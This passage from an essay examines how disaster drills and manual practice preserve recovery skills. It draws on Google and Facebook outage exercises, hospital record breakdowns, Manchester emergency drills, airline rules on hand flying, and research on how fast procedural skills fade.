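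Most of these faults had little to do with individual skill. More practice at repairing servers would not have helped engineers who were locked out of their workstations get in sooner. Google had to change who could approve spending, where it kept the alarm settings and how people found the emergency plan. DiRT therefore seems to have improved Google's ability to respond more than it improved any one person's ability to diagnose a fault.

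One result from Google's DiRT exercises does show people improving. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 did, and the organizers discovered that the line could hold only 40. Such before-and-after measurements of how people respond are rare, but this one was made in a second drill, not a real emergency, and following a known plan is easier than diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

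Real disasters have still surprised Google. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy, which hit the eastern United States in October 2012, "corrected a lot of our assumptions". Slides from Google dated November 2023 list "muscle memory" as one purpose of DiRT, to help contain real incidents sooner. That benefit is plausible, but Krishnan's article gives no response times to show whether drilled teams are faster.

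### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook had run "storm" drills for years before its worst known outage tested them. According to Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), the cause was a maintenance command meant only to check how much capacity was available on the backbone, the network that links the company's data centers. The command disconnected the whole backbone, and the auditing tool that should have stopped it had a bug.

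A second failure followed automatically. Facebook's smaller facilities run servers that translate its web names into the numerical addresses computers use. These servers send out the routes other networks need to reach them, but stop if they lose contact with the data centers, because this normally means their own connection is faulty. This time, all of them lost contact at once and stopped sending out routes. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could not reach them to look up Facebook's addresses.

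The loss of these address servers also disabled many of the engineers' internal tools. The normal network and the separate emergency network were both down, so staff had to get through the data centers' physical security and then work on equipment designed to be hard to alter before they could confirm the cause and restore the backbone.

According to Facebook, the storm drills helped with the next stage, bringing the services back. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, so staff had to let the load return gradually, and they did so without another system-wide failure. A drill that takes a region offline also requires staff to bring it back, so they had practised this part of recovery, which is needed whatever the cause of the failure.

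The drills had prepared staff well for the last stage of the October 2021 recovery but poorly for the first stages, which delayed everything else. Facebook acknowledged that it had never run a storm that simulated the loss of the global backbone. Taking down one region leaves the others connected, so the engineers who respond probably still have most of their usual tools and access. In October 2021 they lost these along with the service. Facebook said it would look for ways to simulate such an event, but it also defended the security measures that had slowed its engineers, arguing that the daily protection justified the delay.

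Giving notice may also have made the drills easier. In 2016, SiliconANGLE reported that signs on the walls announced upcoming drills even to the staff who restocked the kitchens at headquarters. Organizers once forgot to warn other offices, and the change in traffic surprised people there.

The company has since made its storms harsher. In the power-loss tests that Meta described in 2026, staff cut power to an entire region without taking protective steps first. They then waited about as long as a real response typically takes before isolating the region from the rest of the network. Meta built up to this in stages, starting with regions not yet in service, then its newest and smallest live regions, and finally large ones.

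Preparing for these tests exposed a problem much like the one in 2021. The software that starts every other service in a region is itself made up of services that need starting, and some might depend on others that were not yet running. Meta now checks for these circular dependencies automatically and has a recovery kit to break any that remain. Meta says the exercises trained its engineers as well as its infrastructure, but it gives no measure of what the engineers learned. Most of the storms so far have tested storage and databases, and Meta was still working towards tests on regions serving live user traffic. Losing even a large region is also a smaller failure than losing the backbone that connects all the regions.

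### Hospitals without electronic records

Hospitals offer a different test of fallback, which is how a function continues, usually in reduced form, when the system that normally runs it is unavailable or distrusted. When electronic patient records fail, staff have to keep treating patients until engineers repair the system, using paper, telephones and whatever backup they have.

*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* studied several emergency departments that lost their records. Two recorded patients on paper and another used a spreadsheet-based backup. Workload rose substantially, but the effect on crowding varied, as measured by how long patients stayed and how full the departments were. The researchers could not establish that the breakdown caused these differences, and staff may have made errors when they later copied the backup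 data into the restored system.

Surgery also appears to slow down. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of earlier research, cites a comparison in which patients affected by a records outage spent 10% longer in the operating room than other patients, and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. These averages are little help in judging the rarer cases in which a missing allergy warning or a mislabelled sample does serious harm.

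Safety reports give a better idea of how such harm could arise. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a 2026 study of expert opinion in western Austria, draws on earlier analyses of safety reports, which point to particular hazards in identifying patients and communicating clinical information during an outage. The software normally checks identities, warns of mistakes and sends results to the right place. Without it, staff have to do this work themselves while also copying information by hand, so they make more errors and are less likely to catch them.

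Bainbridge's argument applies here in a slightly different form, because a nurse may remember how to fill in a paper chart but have lost the habit of checking what the computer has always checked. A useful drill would therefore include identifying patients, delivering test results and reconciling the paper with the electronic record afterwards. The Austrian study recommends tested procedures and a clear decision about who can order the switch to paper and back. The emergency department study likewise describes preparation as "most likely" a key element in managing a breakdown. This view is sensible, but the study compared normal days with days without records, so it cannot show whether staff who had rehearsed would have coped better.

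### Do exercises improve the real response?

Health services have studied their exercises more than software companies have, but mostly by asking participants what they thought. Kirkpatrick's model, often used in health education to evaluate training, separates satisfaction with the training from what people learned, whether they later behaved differently and whether results improved. Much of the evidence on exercises concerns satisfaction and confidence.

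Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies that offered lessons on designing exercises. Most involved tabletop exercises, and ten evaluated a single exercise. The studies relied largely on participants' questionnaires, debriefs and the organizers' own reflections, though one surveyed people again after one month and six months. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The reviewers were looking for ways to improve exercises, not for proof that they work, so the findings do not count against exercises. But they describe research on how exercises affect performance in real emergencies as underdeveloped.

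Participants usually rate exercises favourably. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (2024), more than 85% of participants in national tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency, but nobody could check whether they were right. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (2014), on exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps. Countries that had exercised together said this had improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, but this was also their own assessment.

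Large emergencies don't provide much better evidence, because they are too rare for researchers to easily use statistics to find out what predicts a good response. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014) notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, with little systematic data on which efforts worked.

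Health services in Manchester held two disaster exercises in March 2017. The first, Elsa, was a tabletop exercise in which 108 people, mainly commanders, tested a new plan by distributing about 400 imaginary casualties among hospitals. A week later, in Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff responded in real time to a simulated attack on Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena and left 116 needing hospital treatment.

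Between August and December, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the Arena bombing. They compared the 36 who had taken part in an exercise with the 50 who had not, using 18 ratings of their preparation and response. The only clear difference was in personal training, which those who had taken part rated at 3.61 on average and the others at 3.06. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even with 18 comparisons. The groups rated their own performance on the night almost the same, at 4.06 and 3.94, and did not differ clearly on coordination or communication.

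The interviews suggest that Socrates helped people who had missed it as well as those who attended, so the results may not mean that exercises make people feel better prepared without making them respond better. A comparison of individuals would miss any improvement that reached both groups. On the night, the health services decided to use the new casualty plan, although it was still under development, because Socrates had given them confidence in it. Hospitals then knew how many patients to expect without a round of phone calls, which helped everyone on duty. Some of those who had missed the exercise also said they had relied on colleagues who had been there.

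Interviewees also described changes in behaviour, not just confidence. One had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries and was sure that this had changed which patients went to surgery. Others said that hospitals had fixed problems with the supply of blood after Socrates exposed them. I see no reason to dismiss these accounts.

They still fall short of the "strong objective evidence" that Skryabina and colleagues claim, because the volunteers recalled the night months later and nobody timed or scored their work.

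The more realistic exercise seems to have helped more of those who attended. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. The numbers are small, and Elsa was designed mainly for commanders, while most respondents had worked directly with patients or in other operational roles. Both exercises were also very recent. One interviewee panicked for a couple of minutes, then found an action card and fell into "training mode", but did not know whether the same would have happened six months after the exercise.

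The police response that night shows that an exercise achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. In May 2016, a year before the bombing, an exercise called Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre. Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that the public inquiry found the force duty officer, the inspector who first takes charge, was overwhelmed in that exercise. An inspector also warned a senior officer of the risk during an official inspection the same year. The officer on duty during the real attack was also overburdened.

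Greater Manchester Police accepted in 2022 that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the duty officer's workload. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the inquiry also found that some agencies had no system for ensuring that staff learned from the exercises they attended. The hospitals fixed some simple problems in the two months they had after Exercise Socrates, but the duty officer still had too much to do even though the police had a year to make changes after Exercise Winchester Accord.

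## What manual flying practice do aviation rules require?

Airline pilots can practise recovery on an ordinary working day by switching off the automation and flying by hand, which few other workers can do. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift. US rules require airline pilots to perform certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, mostly once every two years, and to have made a few recent takeoffs and landings. They set no minimum number of hours of hand flying per month or year. US regulators encourage hand flying on ordinary flights but leave the amount to airlines and their pilots.

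In manual flight operations, the pilot physically controls the aircraft's pitch, roll, yaw or thrust. Some automation may still be running, such as an autothrottle that sets engine power or a flight director that shows the pilot on a display where to steer. Two pilots flying by hand can therefore be doing very different amounts of the work.

### The binding US rules

eCFR's *Pilots*, the online text of a regulation known as 14 CFR 121.423, lists the manoeuvres that US airlines must include in their training:

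- slow flight, at speeds just above the stall warning;
- flying without reliable airspeed readings;
- departing and arriving by instruments;
- recovering from an upset, such as an extreme bank or a nose that is far too high;
- recovering from a bounced landing;
- recovering from a full stall, with an instructor guiding the pilot.

Pilots must complete these satisfactorily every 24 months, except the bounced landing, which they repeat every 36 months. They do so in an advanced full flight simulator. An airline that cannot get enough simulator time may ask to use another method for up to a year. The regulation sets no minimum time for any of these exercises.

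The airspeed exercise resembles what the crew of Qantas flight 72 faced. Pilots learn to ignore the faulty readings and fly by the nose angle and engine power. They practice deciding which instruments to believe as well as handling the controls.

A separate rule on recent experience, 14 CFR 121.439 (eCFR, *Pilot qualification*), requires a pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, either in the same type of aircraft or in a simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more supervised by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach in the lowest visibility the airline is approved for. FLYING Magazine's *Comparing Currency* describes renewing this qualification in a simulator as routine.

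The recency rule does not require pilots to fly these takeoffs and landings by hand. Even if they do, the minimum is small. If each takeoff and landing together involve ten minutes of hand flying, three of them would add up to half an hour in 90 days, compared with about 30 hours under a requirement of ten hours a month. Many pilots take off and land far more often than the rule requires, depending on their schedules.

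### Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447

The manoeuvres became compulsory after a crash near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009. Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching the airport when its speed fell too low, and neither pilot noticed. The control column began to shake, warning that the wings were about to stall, which means losing lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled back on the column. The aircraft stalled and hit a house, killing everyone on board and one person on the ground.

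A month before the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had proposed a broad overhaul of crew training. The crash shifted the agency's focus to rare, dangerous events. In 2010, Congress ordered it to require training in stalls and upsets, and in November 2013 the FAA issued a narrower rule centered on such events. Airlines had until March 2019, ten years after the accident, to comply with the new flight training requirements.

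In that rule, FAA (2013) identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the new requirements might have prevented or made less severe. The accidents killed 601 people. That total can't be used as an estimate of deaths from a lack of hand flying, because the rule also covered other training and one of the crews took off from the wrong runway. The agency judged that the new exercises would probably have helped the Colgan crew, which is reasonable but can't be tested.

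Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic less than four months after the Colgan accident, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The exercise on unreliable airspeed prepares pilots for this kind of failure. The French crash is harder to connect to the American rule than Colgan is, because the 11 accidents on the FAA's list all involved US airlines.

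The Colgan captain's main problem may have been the wrong kind of practice rather than too little of it. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and accident investigator, argues in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that airlines had been drilling the wrong response to a stall. Older simulators could not reproduce a full stall, so pilots practised recovering only from the stall warning, and instructors marked them on whether they could do it without losing altitude. They learned to add power and hold the nose up. Cox had thought that experienced pilots knew better, until a former colleague and five others died in 1996 after a crew deliberately stalled a DC-8 on a test flight and then kept the nose high. A senior manager at the airline had insisted on recovering with power, and pilots had been able to practise this in the company's simulator.

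The 2013 rule describes a similar case, the crash of American Airlines flight 587 in November 2001. The first officer responded to turbulence from another aircraft with violent rudder movements that tore off the tail fin, and 265 people died. Investigators found that one of the airline's simulator exercises could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what such turbulence does and encouraged aggressive corrections. Drills can strengthen harmful habits as well as useful ones, so an airline that only counts how often its pilots practise could be making them worse without knowing it.

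Cox considers the new stall training an unequivocal success for airlines. By his count, stalls caused accidents to 20 large jets and turboprops in the United States between 1996 and 2008. When he wrote, more than a decade after the Colgan crash, no airline pilot had since crashed by mishandling a stall. That change is impressive, and it is measured in accidents rather than pilots' opinions of their training. It is difficult to credit the rule alone, however, because airlines did not have to comply until 2019, and the FAA had already published guidance on stall training in 2012 and raised the qualifications for new first officers in 2013.

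### Advice to fly by hand on ordinary flights

Practising a manoeuvre every two years does little to replace the routine practice that pilots have lost to the autopilot. The FAA addresses this through an advisory circular, which has no legal force. *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand in normal service, including "at least periodically, the entire departure and arrival phases and potentially the entire flight". The FAA still listed the circular as active in January 2026.

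The circular recommends practising with different combinations of automation. A pilot might fly with the flight director and autothrottle on, then turn off one or both. With everything off, the pilot has to work out from speed, altitude and position where the aircraft is going and what to do next, so the exercise covers thinking as well as control. In a 2014 NASA simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that pilots sometimes struggled with this mental work.

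The captain is supposed to decide when hand flying is appropriate, based on the weather, traffic, time of day, tiredness and the crew's experience. The FAA advises airlines against blanket instructions such as never flying by hand at night. It also wants them to make special arrangements for long flights that carry three or four pilots so the crew can take turns resting. These pilots share one landing, so some of them get very little time at the controls.

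The circular also covers simulator training. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not show a pilot's actual skill. As one alternative, it suggests a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. An airline may follow all, some or none of these recommendations as long as it meets the binding rules.

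### Why not set a quota?

The circular advises against quotas for hand flying "unless based on validated scientific evidence". As an example of what to avoid, it gives a policy that pilots "shall fly manually at least 10 hours/month". Some of the confusion about compulsory hours may come from readers who saw only that figure and took it for a requirement.

Lack of evidence is the only reason the FAA gives, but there are practical reasons too. Hours are a poor measure of practice, because a pilot who follows the flight director in calm air gets the same credit as one who descends through changing winds without it. The Flight Safety Foundation tested 30 experienced US airline pilots in 2010, and their average scores on basic instrument manoeuvres fell below the FAA's standard, although 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots may have misreported how often they did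 so, but the results suggest that regular hand flying does not guarantee skill at every manoeuvre.

A quota would also be much harder for some pilots to meet than for others. FAA officials have estimated that automation is in use for 90% of flying time. If a two-pilot crew flew a hypothetical 70 hours a month, the remaining 10% would be seven hours, or three and a half per pilot. A quota of ten hours each would nearly triple that. Short-haul pilots might meet it by flying more of each climb and descent by hand, but long-haul pilots make few takeoffs and landings and spend most of their time at altitudes where airlines require the autopilot. Near the end of the month, a pilot who was short of hours might disconnect the autopilot in conditions where it should have stayed on.

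These are good reasons not to adopt ten hours or any other round number, but they do not justify having no minimum. An inspector can check whether a pilot has met a quota but cannot easily check whether an airline has encouraged hand flying. A requirement could also specify tasks instead of time, such as a certain number of approaches each quarter without the flight director, with exemptions for bad weather. The rule on recent takeoffs and landings already counts tasks. Relying on the captain's judgement, as the FAA prefers, works only if airlines give captains real freedom to use it.

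### Europe's more cautious advice

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies on advice. Its Safety Information Bulletin 2013-05R1, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), encourages airlines to include hand flying in training and "when feasible" on ordinary flights. EASA notes that the FAA circular allows extensive manual flight in normal operations, but says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise. EASA did not consider the problem serious enough for a compulsory safety directive.

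The FAA and EASA agree on most of the details. Both want pilots to consider the weather, traffic and workload, and both accept that some procedures require the autopilot. But the FAA asks airlines to permit and encourage hand flying unless circumstances count against it, while EASA wants them to identify suitable opportunities for it and write the conditions into their manuals.

According to EASA, some European airlines have used this freedom to require full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Pilots with the same licence could therefore get very different amounts of practice at different airlines.

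### The case for leaving the autopilot on

Airlines have strong reasons to prefer automation. EASA credits it with making routine procedures more precise and timely, reducing errors, and freeing pilots to monitor the wider situation. It also makes room for more aircraft. Above 29,000 feet, the minimum vertical separation has fallen from 2,000 feet to 1,000, and airlines require pilots to use the autopilot to hold altitude there. Satellite-guided routes save fuel and let aircraft reach airports in difficult terrain.

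Hand flying also takes up the attention of both pilots, because one has to steer while the other watches more closely and handles everything else. A pilot who practises on a busy approach may gain skill but miss another aircraft or an incorrect altitude. A 1994 study by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found monitoring errors in 31 of the 37 airline accidents it reviewed.

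When pilots practice hand flying on a passenger flight, the passengers bear a small extra risk, while the benefit goes mostly to passengers on some later flight when the automation fails. Netflix's experiments on paying customers involved a similar trade-off. Airlines can limit the risk by confining hand flying to good weather and light traffic, but practice may be least useful in those conditions because they least resemble an emergency.

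The argument for automation is therefore strongest in crowded airspace, in bad weather and at high altitude. It is weaker on a quiet descent in clear skies, where the second pilot has time to monitor and either pilot can re-engage the autopilot in seconds. A policy of full automation everywhere also eliminates this relatively low-risk practice.

### What happens on ordinary flights

The best independent look at airline practice is ten years old. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) draws on auditors' visits to nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which sounds like the FAA's own advice. But its senior managers told the auditors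 that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and nobody had industry-wide data to check the FAA's 90% estimate. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots should train in hand flying, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most pilots being tested "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" because mistakes would count against them.

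The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots got enough opportunity to practise. The agency agreed, and pointed to the manoeuvres in its 2013 rule. The auditors replied that it had not explained how it knew these were sufficient. This was a real weakness, since a list of compulsory exercises does not show how much practice a pilot needs between them. The auditors' visits took place before the new manoeuvres became compulsory and before the FAA issued its 2022 circular, so conditions may have improved.

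Later but less rigorous evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. Some of the other 64% may work for airlines with sensible limits, since even the FAA expects pilots to keep the autopilot on in some conditions.

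In the same year, the United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, to study the subject. Their request, *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, reports that 92% of accidents worldwide between 2009 and 2016 that involved managing the flight path also involved a manual flying error that caused or contributed to the accident. The figure covers only accidents in which control of the aircraft's path was already an issue, so a high share is not surprising. It also doesn't show how many of those pilots were out of practice, or how often pilots with similar training took over successfully.

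An ICAO working group has since reached a similar conclusion. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that the group found training and guidance have not kept up with cockpit technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand flying. Pilots' representatives agree. In *Union Urges 'Back-to-Basics' Approach to Pilot Skills*, Ewing quotes Wendy Morse of the Air Line Pilots Association, who wants pilots to "go back to our roots" and keep up their manual flying throughout their careers. The union has an interest here because it is also campaigning against proposals for single-pilot airliners.

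The most recent survey helps to explain why pilots don't practise even where the rules allow it. Sunjoo Advani, who runs the consultancy International Development of Technology, questioned training managers and chief pilots at airlines around the world and presented the results in a 2025 talk prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), respondents said many airlines discourage or prohibit hand flying on passenger flights. They also said pilots fear flight-data monitoring, in which airlines search recordings from each flight for departures from normal limits. Pilots are more likely to stray outside those limits when flying by hand, and they "don't want to show up as being the bad guys".

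This fear makes it harder to follow EASA's advice to use the same monitoring to see how hand flying affects precision, so that airlines can adjust their policies. If pilots expect blame for every deviation, they will leave the autopilot on, and the recordings of smooth flights won't show whether they could manage without it. An airline could reduce the problem by treating deviations during declared practice as information for its training department, while still acting on dangerous ones. Advani also complained that safety departments tell training departments to fix hard landings when neither knows the cause.

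Another comment in the survey was that inexperienced pilots practise hand flying less than experienced ones. If that is generally true, leaving the choice to individual pilots gives the least practice to those who need it most. This also raises Bainbridge's worry about never-skilling again. A new first officer may be less comfortable disconnecting the autopilot than a captain with thousands of hours, for fear of making a recorded mistake in front of the captain.

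The survey is too small to show how common any of this is. Halldale's article gives the number of airlines as both 22 and 23 and misnumbers the FAA circular, so its other details may also be unreliable. About 30% of respondents admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. Every European respondent reported training pilots in manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. But EASA describes European airlines that require full automation outside takeoff and landing, so the survey may have missed those airlines, or the managers may have overstated their training. Advani also questioned some of the European answers.

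Advani also described what pilots did at the controls, which is more informative than their managers' reports. In data from one large airline outside Europe, 25 to 30% of pilots began using a lot of rudder after they disconnected the autopilot on approach, though their landings were not necessarily bad. Separately, a senior examiner struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, an Airbus-style backup mode in which the computers help the pilot much less. One airline and one examiner cannot represent the profession, but they show that seniority and a valid licence do not ensure fluent hand flying.

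Pilots may soon have even fewer chances to practise flying by hand. They now do so mainly during takeoff and landing, and US rules forbid using the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff unless the FAA has approved a lower height. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, reports that in October 2026 the agency proposed conditions for what would be the first automated takeoff system on a commercial passenger jet. The proposal concerns the runway distance the aircraft needs, not pilots' skills. As of July 2026, the rules on compulsory manoeuvres and recent experience had not changed since June 2024. The recent-experience rule counts takeoffs without specifying that a person must fly them, so automated takeoffs would apparently count towards keeping a pilot qualified.

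## How fast does recovery skill fade, and how much practice keeps it?

US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, but need to practise recovering from a full stall only every 24 months. Whether those intervals are short enough depends on how quickly each skill fades. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1900s, often by testing themselves. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes one of them, Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, then practised again for 11 days. He and other early experimenters usually could not match their old performance at first, but they relearned the skill much faster than they had first learned it.

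Quick relearning is little help to someone who has to take over from a failed machine, because the first attempt may decide the outcome. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972) reviewed the research for NASA, which was planning missions too long for astronauts to rely on training before launch. It reported that performance drops most on the first trial after a break. A test that averages ten attempts therefore overstates how prepared an out-of-practice person is.

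### Two attempts to measure the loss

Researchers who combine many studies need a common scale, since one experiment may count typing errors and another the seconds taken to insert a breathing tube. They use a statistic called d:

d = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If d is −1, the average person now performs worse than 84% of the newly trained group did.

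The best-known meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues in 1998, used 189 data points from 53 articles. Tatel reports that it found almost no skill loss within a day of training (d = −0.01) and a large loss after more than a year (d = −1.4), which would put the average person at about the 8th percentile. Tatel's table of the same results covers 178 data points and gives slightly different figures, 0.02 and −1.27.

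The loss did not grow steadily between those two points. In the table it is −1.01 after one to seven days but only −0.65 after one to three months. Longer breaks don't restore skill, so the loss probably looks smaller because researchers used different tasks for short and long breaks. Some of the tasks, such as memorizing nonsense syllables, had little to do with practical work. About half of the data points came from breaks of a week or less, and only three came from breaks of more than a year.

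*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) draws on far more evidence, with 1,344 effect sizes (individual before-and-after comparisons) from 457 reports. It includes only physical skills, such as surgery, sport or operating equipment. The first two columns of figures below come from this article, and the last comes from Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis.

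| How researchers scored the task | Loss per month, in standard deviations | Half of the training gain lost | All of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | 6.5 months | about 15 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | 13 months | about 27 months |
| Both combined | 0.06 | 11 months | about 30 months |

The dissertation shows where the times come from. Training improved accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations. The line that best fits the later losses starts at 0.25 and rises by 0.08 a month, so the time to lose half of the gain is:

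(0.745 − 0.25) / 0.08 ≈ 6.2 months

Less rounded figures give the published 6.5. Speed takes longer to fall by half partly because training improves it more.

In the new analysis, physical skills hold up much better in the first week than Arthur and colleagues' figures would lead one to expect. When Tatel applied the 1998 method to physical skills alone, using only studies from that period, the loss in accuracy after a week or less was 0.13 instead of about 1. The older analysis also found that accuracy suffered much more than speed, with average losses of 1.02 and 0.33, but in the new analysis the monthly rates of loss for the two are too close to tell apart statistically. The loss also now appears steady, with no particular month at which a skill suddenly disappears.

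The last column of the table is the least reliable, because only 29 of the 493 breaks in Tatel's main analysis lasted more than six months and only 14 more than a year. Many participants had learned an unfamiliar task for an experiment or a course, so the figures are not evidence that a pilot with 20 years' experience would fall to a beginner's level after 15 months. Gardlin and Sitterley found that people who train more at the start retain more, although this advantage shrinks as the break gets longer.

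The losses may also be larger than the averages indicate. In 378 of the dissertation's 1,352 comparisons, people did better after the break than before it. Most of those breaks were short enough for the test to have served as further training, but 122 lasted more than a week. Tatel suspects that participants were relearning during the test, had practised in the meantime, or were working more slowly and so making fewer errors, which could look like improvement.

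The length of the break explained only about 14% of the underlying variation in the accuracy results and 5% in the speed results. Much of the rest must depend on the task, the people and their training. Accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones. Skill at complex tasks also tended to fade less than skill at simple ones, but the real-world tasks were generally more complex, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

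The most encouraging result for anyone planning drills is that accuracy fell more slowly when people had even infrequent chances to perform the task during the break, including earlier tests. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is large compared with the average loss of 0.08. But only a tenth of the accuracy results came from such cases, and the studies differed in other ways too. There was no clear benefit for speed.

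Both meta-analyses leave out much of what recovery requires. Tatel defined a procedural skill as a learned action with a physical component, which includes turning the right valve but not working out which valve has failed. Arthur and colleagues did include mental tasks, and found that skill at them faded more than skill at physical tasks.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the physical and mental sides of flying separately. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers, with an average of 17,844 flying hours. Each pilot flew a full simulator into Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A colleague in the other seat carried out routine requests but had been told not to point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

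The pilots first followed a programmed route with different amounts of help. They flew the arrival with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director, and finally by hand without it. They flew two later phases, the approach and the missed approach, only by hand, with and without the flight director. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. When flying the approach without the flight director, one pilot drifted fully off the line to the runway and two strayed fully off the descent path. On the arrival, pilots missed 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it, but these differences could be due to chance. The clearest weakness was in the busy missed approach, where pilots using the flight director missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.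 Only two pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off, so the skill had lasted well without much use.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and displays the aircraft's position on a map, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All the pilots had learned to do this in their original training, and none reported practising it since. Fifteen of the 16 remembered how the equipment worked and tuned the beacon correctly, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to begin a descent after reading the required altitude aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot made none of the errors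 on the researchers' list.

In the last part, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and then caused three instrument failures. The altimeter lagged, the heading indicator pointed the wrong way, and finally every airspeed reading in the cockpit became false. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases, but they were less thorough about finding the cause. Five of the 16 pilots did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. Six followed the faulty heading indicator off course.

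The airspeed failure was the most dangerous. Fifteen pilots eventually diagnosed it, but a correct diagnosis is of limited use if the aircraft has nearly stalled several times first. Fifteen also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning at least once. Half of them set it off four or more times, and one did so 13 times. After the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power.

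Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar faults. That is plausible, but with so few pilots the study could detect only a very large benefit, and the pilots' own reports do not show how much they had practised or how well.

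The researchers also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. On the programmed route, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% with everything off. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots who stop following what the computer does may lose the ability to do it themselves. Another possible explanation is that easily distracted people navigate badly however much they practise.

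### What can 16 pilots show?

A study this small can establish that a problem exists among experienced, working pilots. One success in 16 is compatible with a true success rate from near zero to about 30%. Even at the top of that range, about 70% of similar pilots would make at least one of the listed errors when navigating alone by beacon. The estimate for four or more stall warnings is less precise, from about 25% to 75%. Real crews would probably do better than these estimates suggest, because a real copilot would speak up.

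The study cannot show that automation caused the errors, because it had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon every day. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots when they were newly trained either, so some of them may never have been much better. The pilots were also volunteers, who may be more confident than their colleagues.

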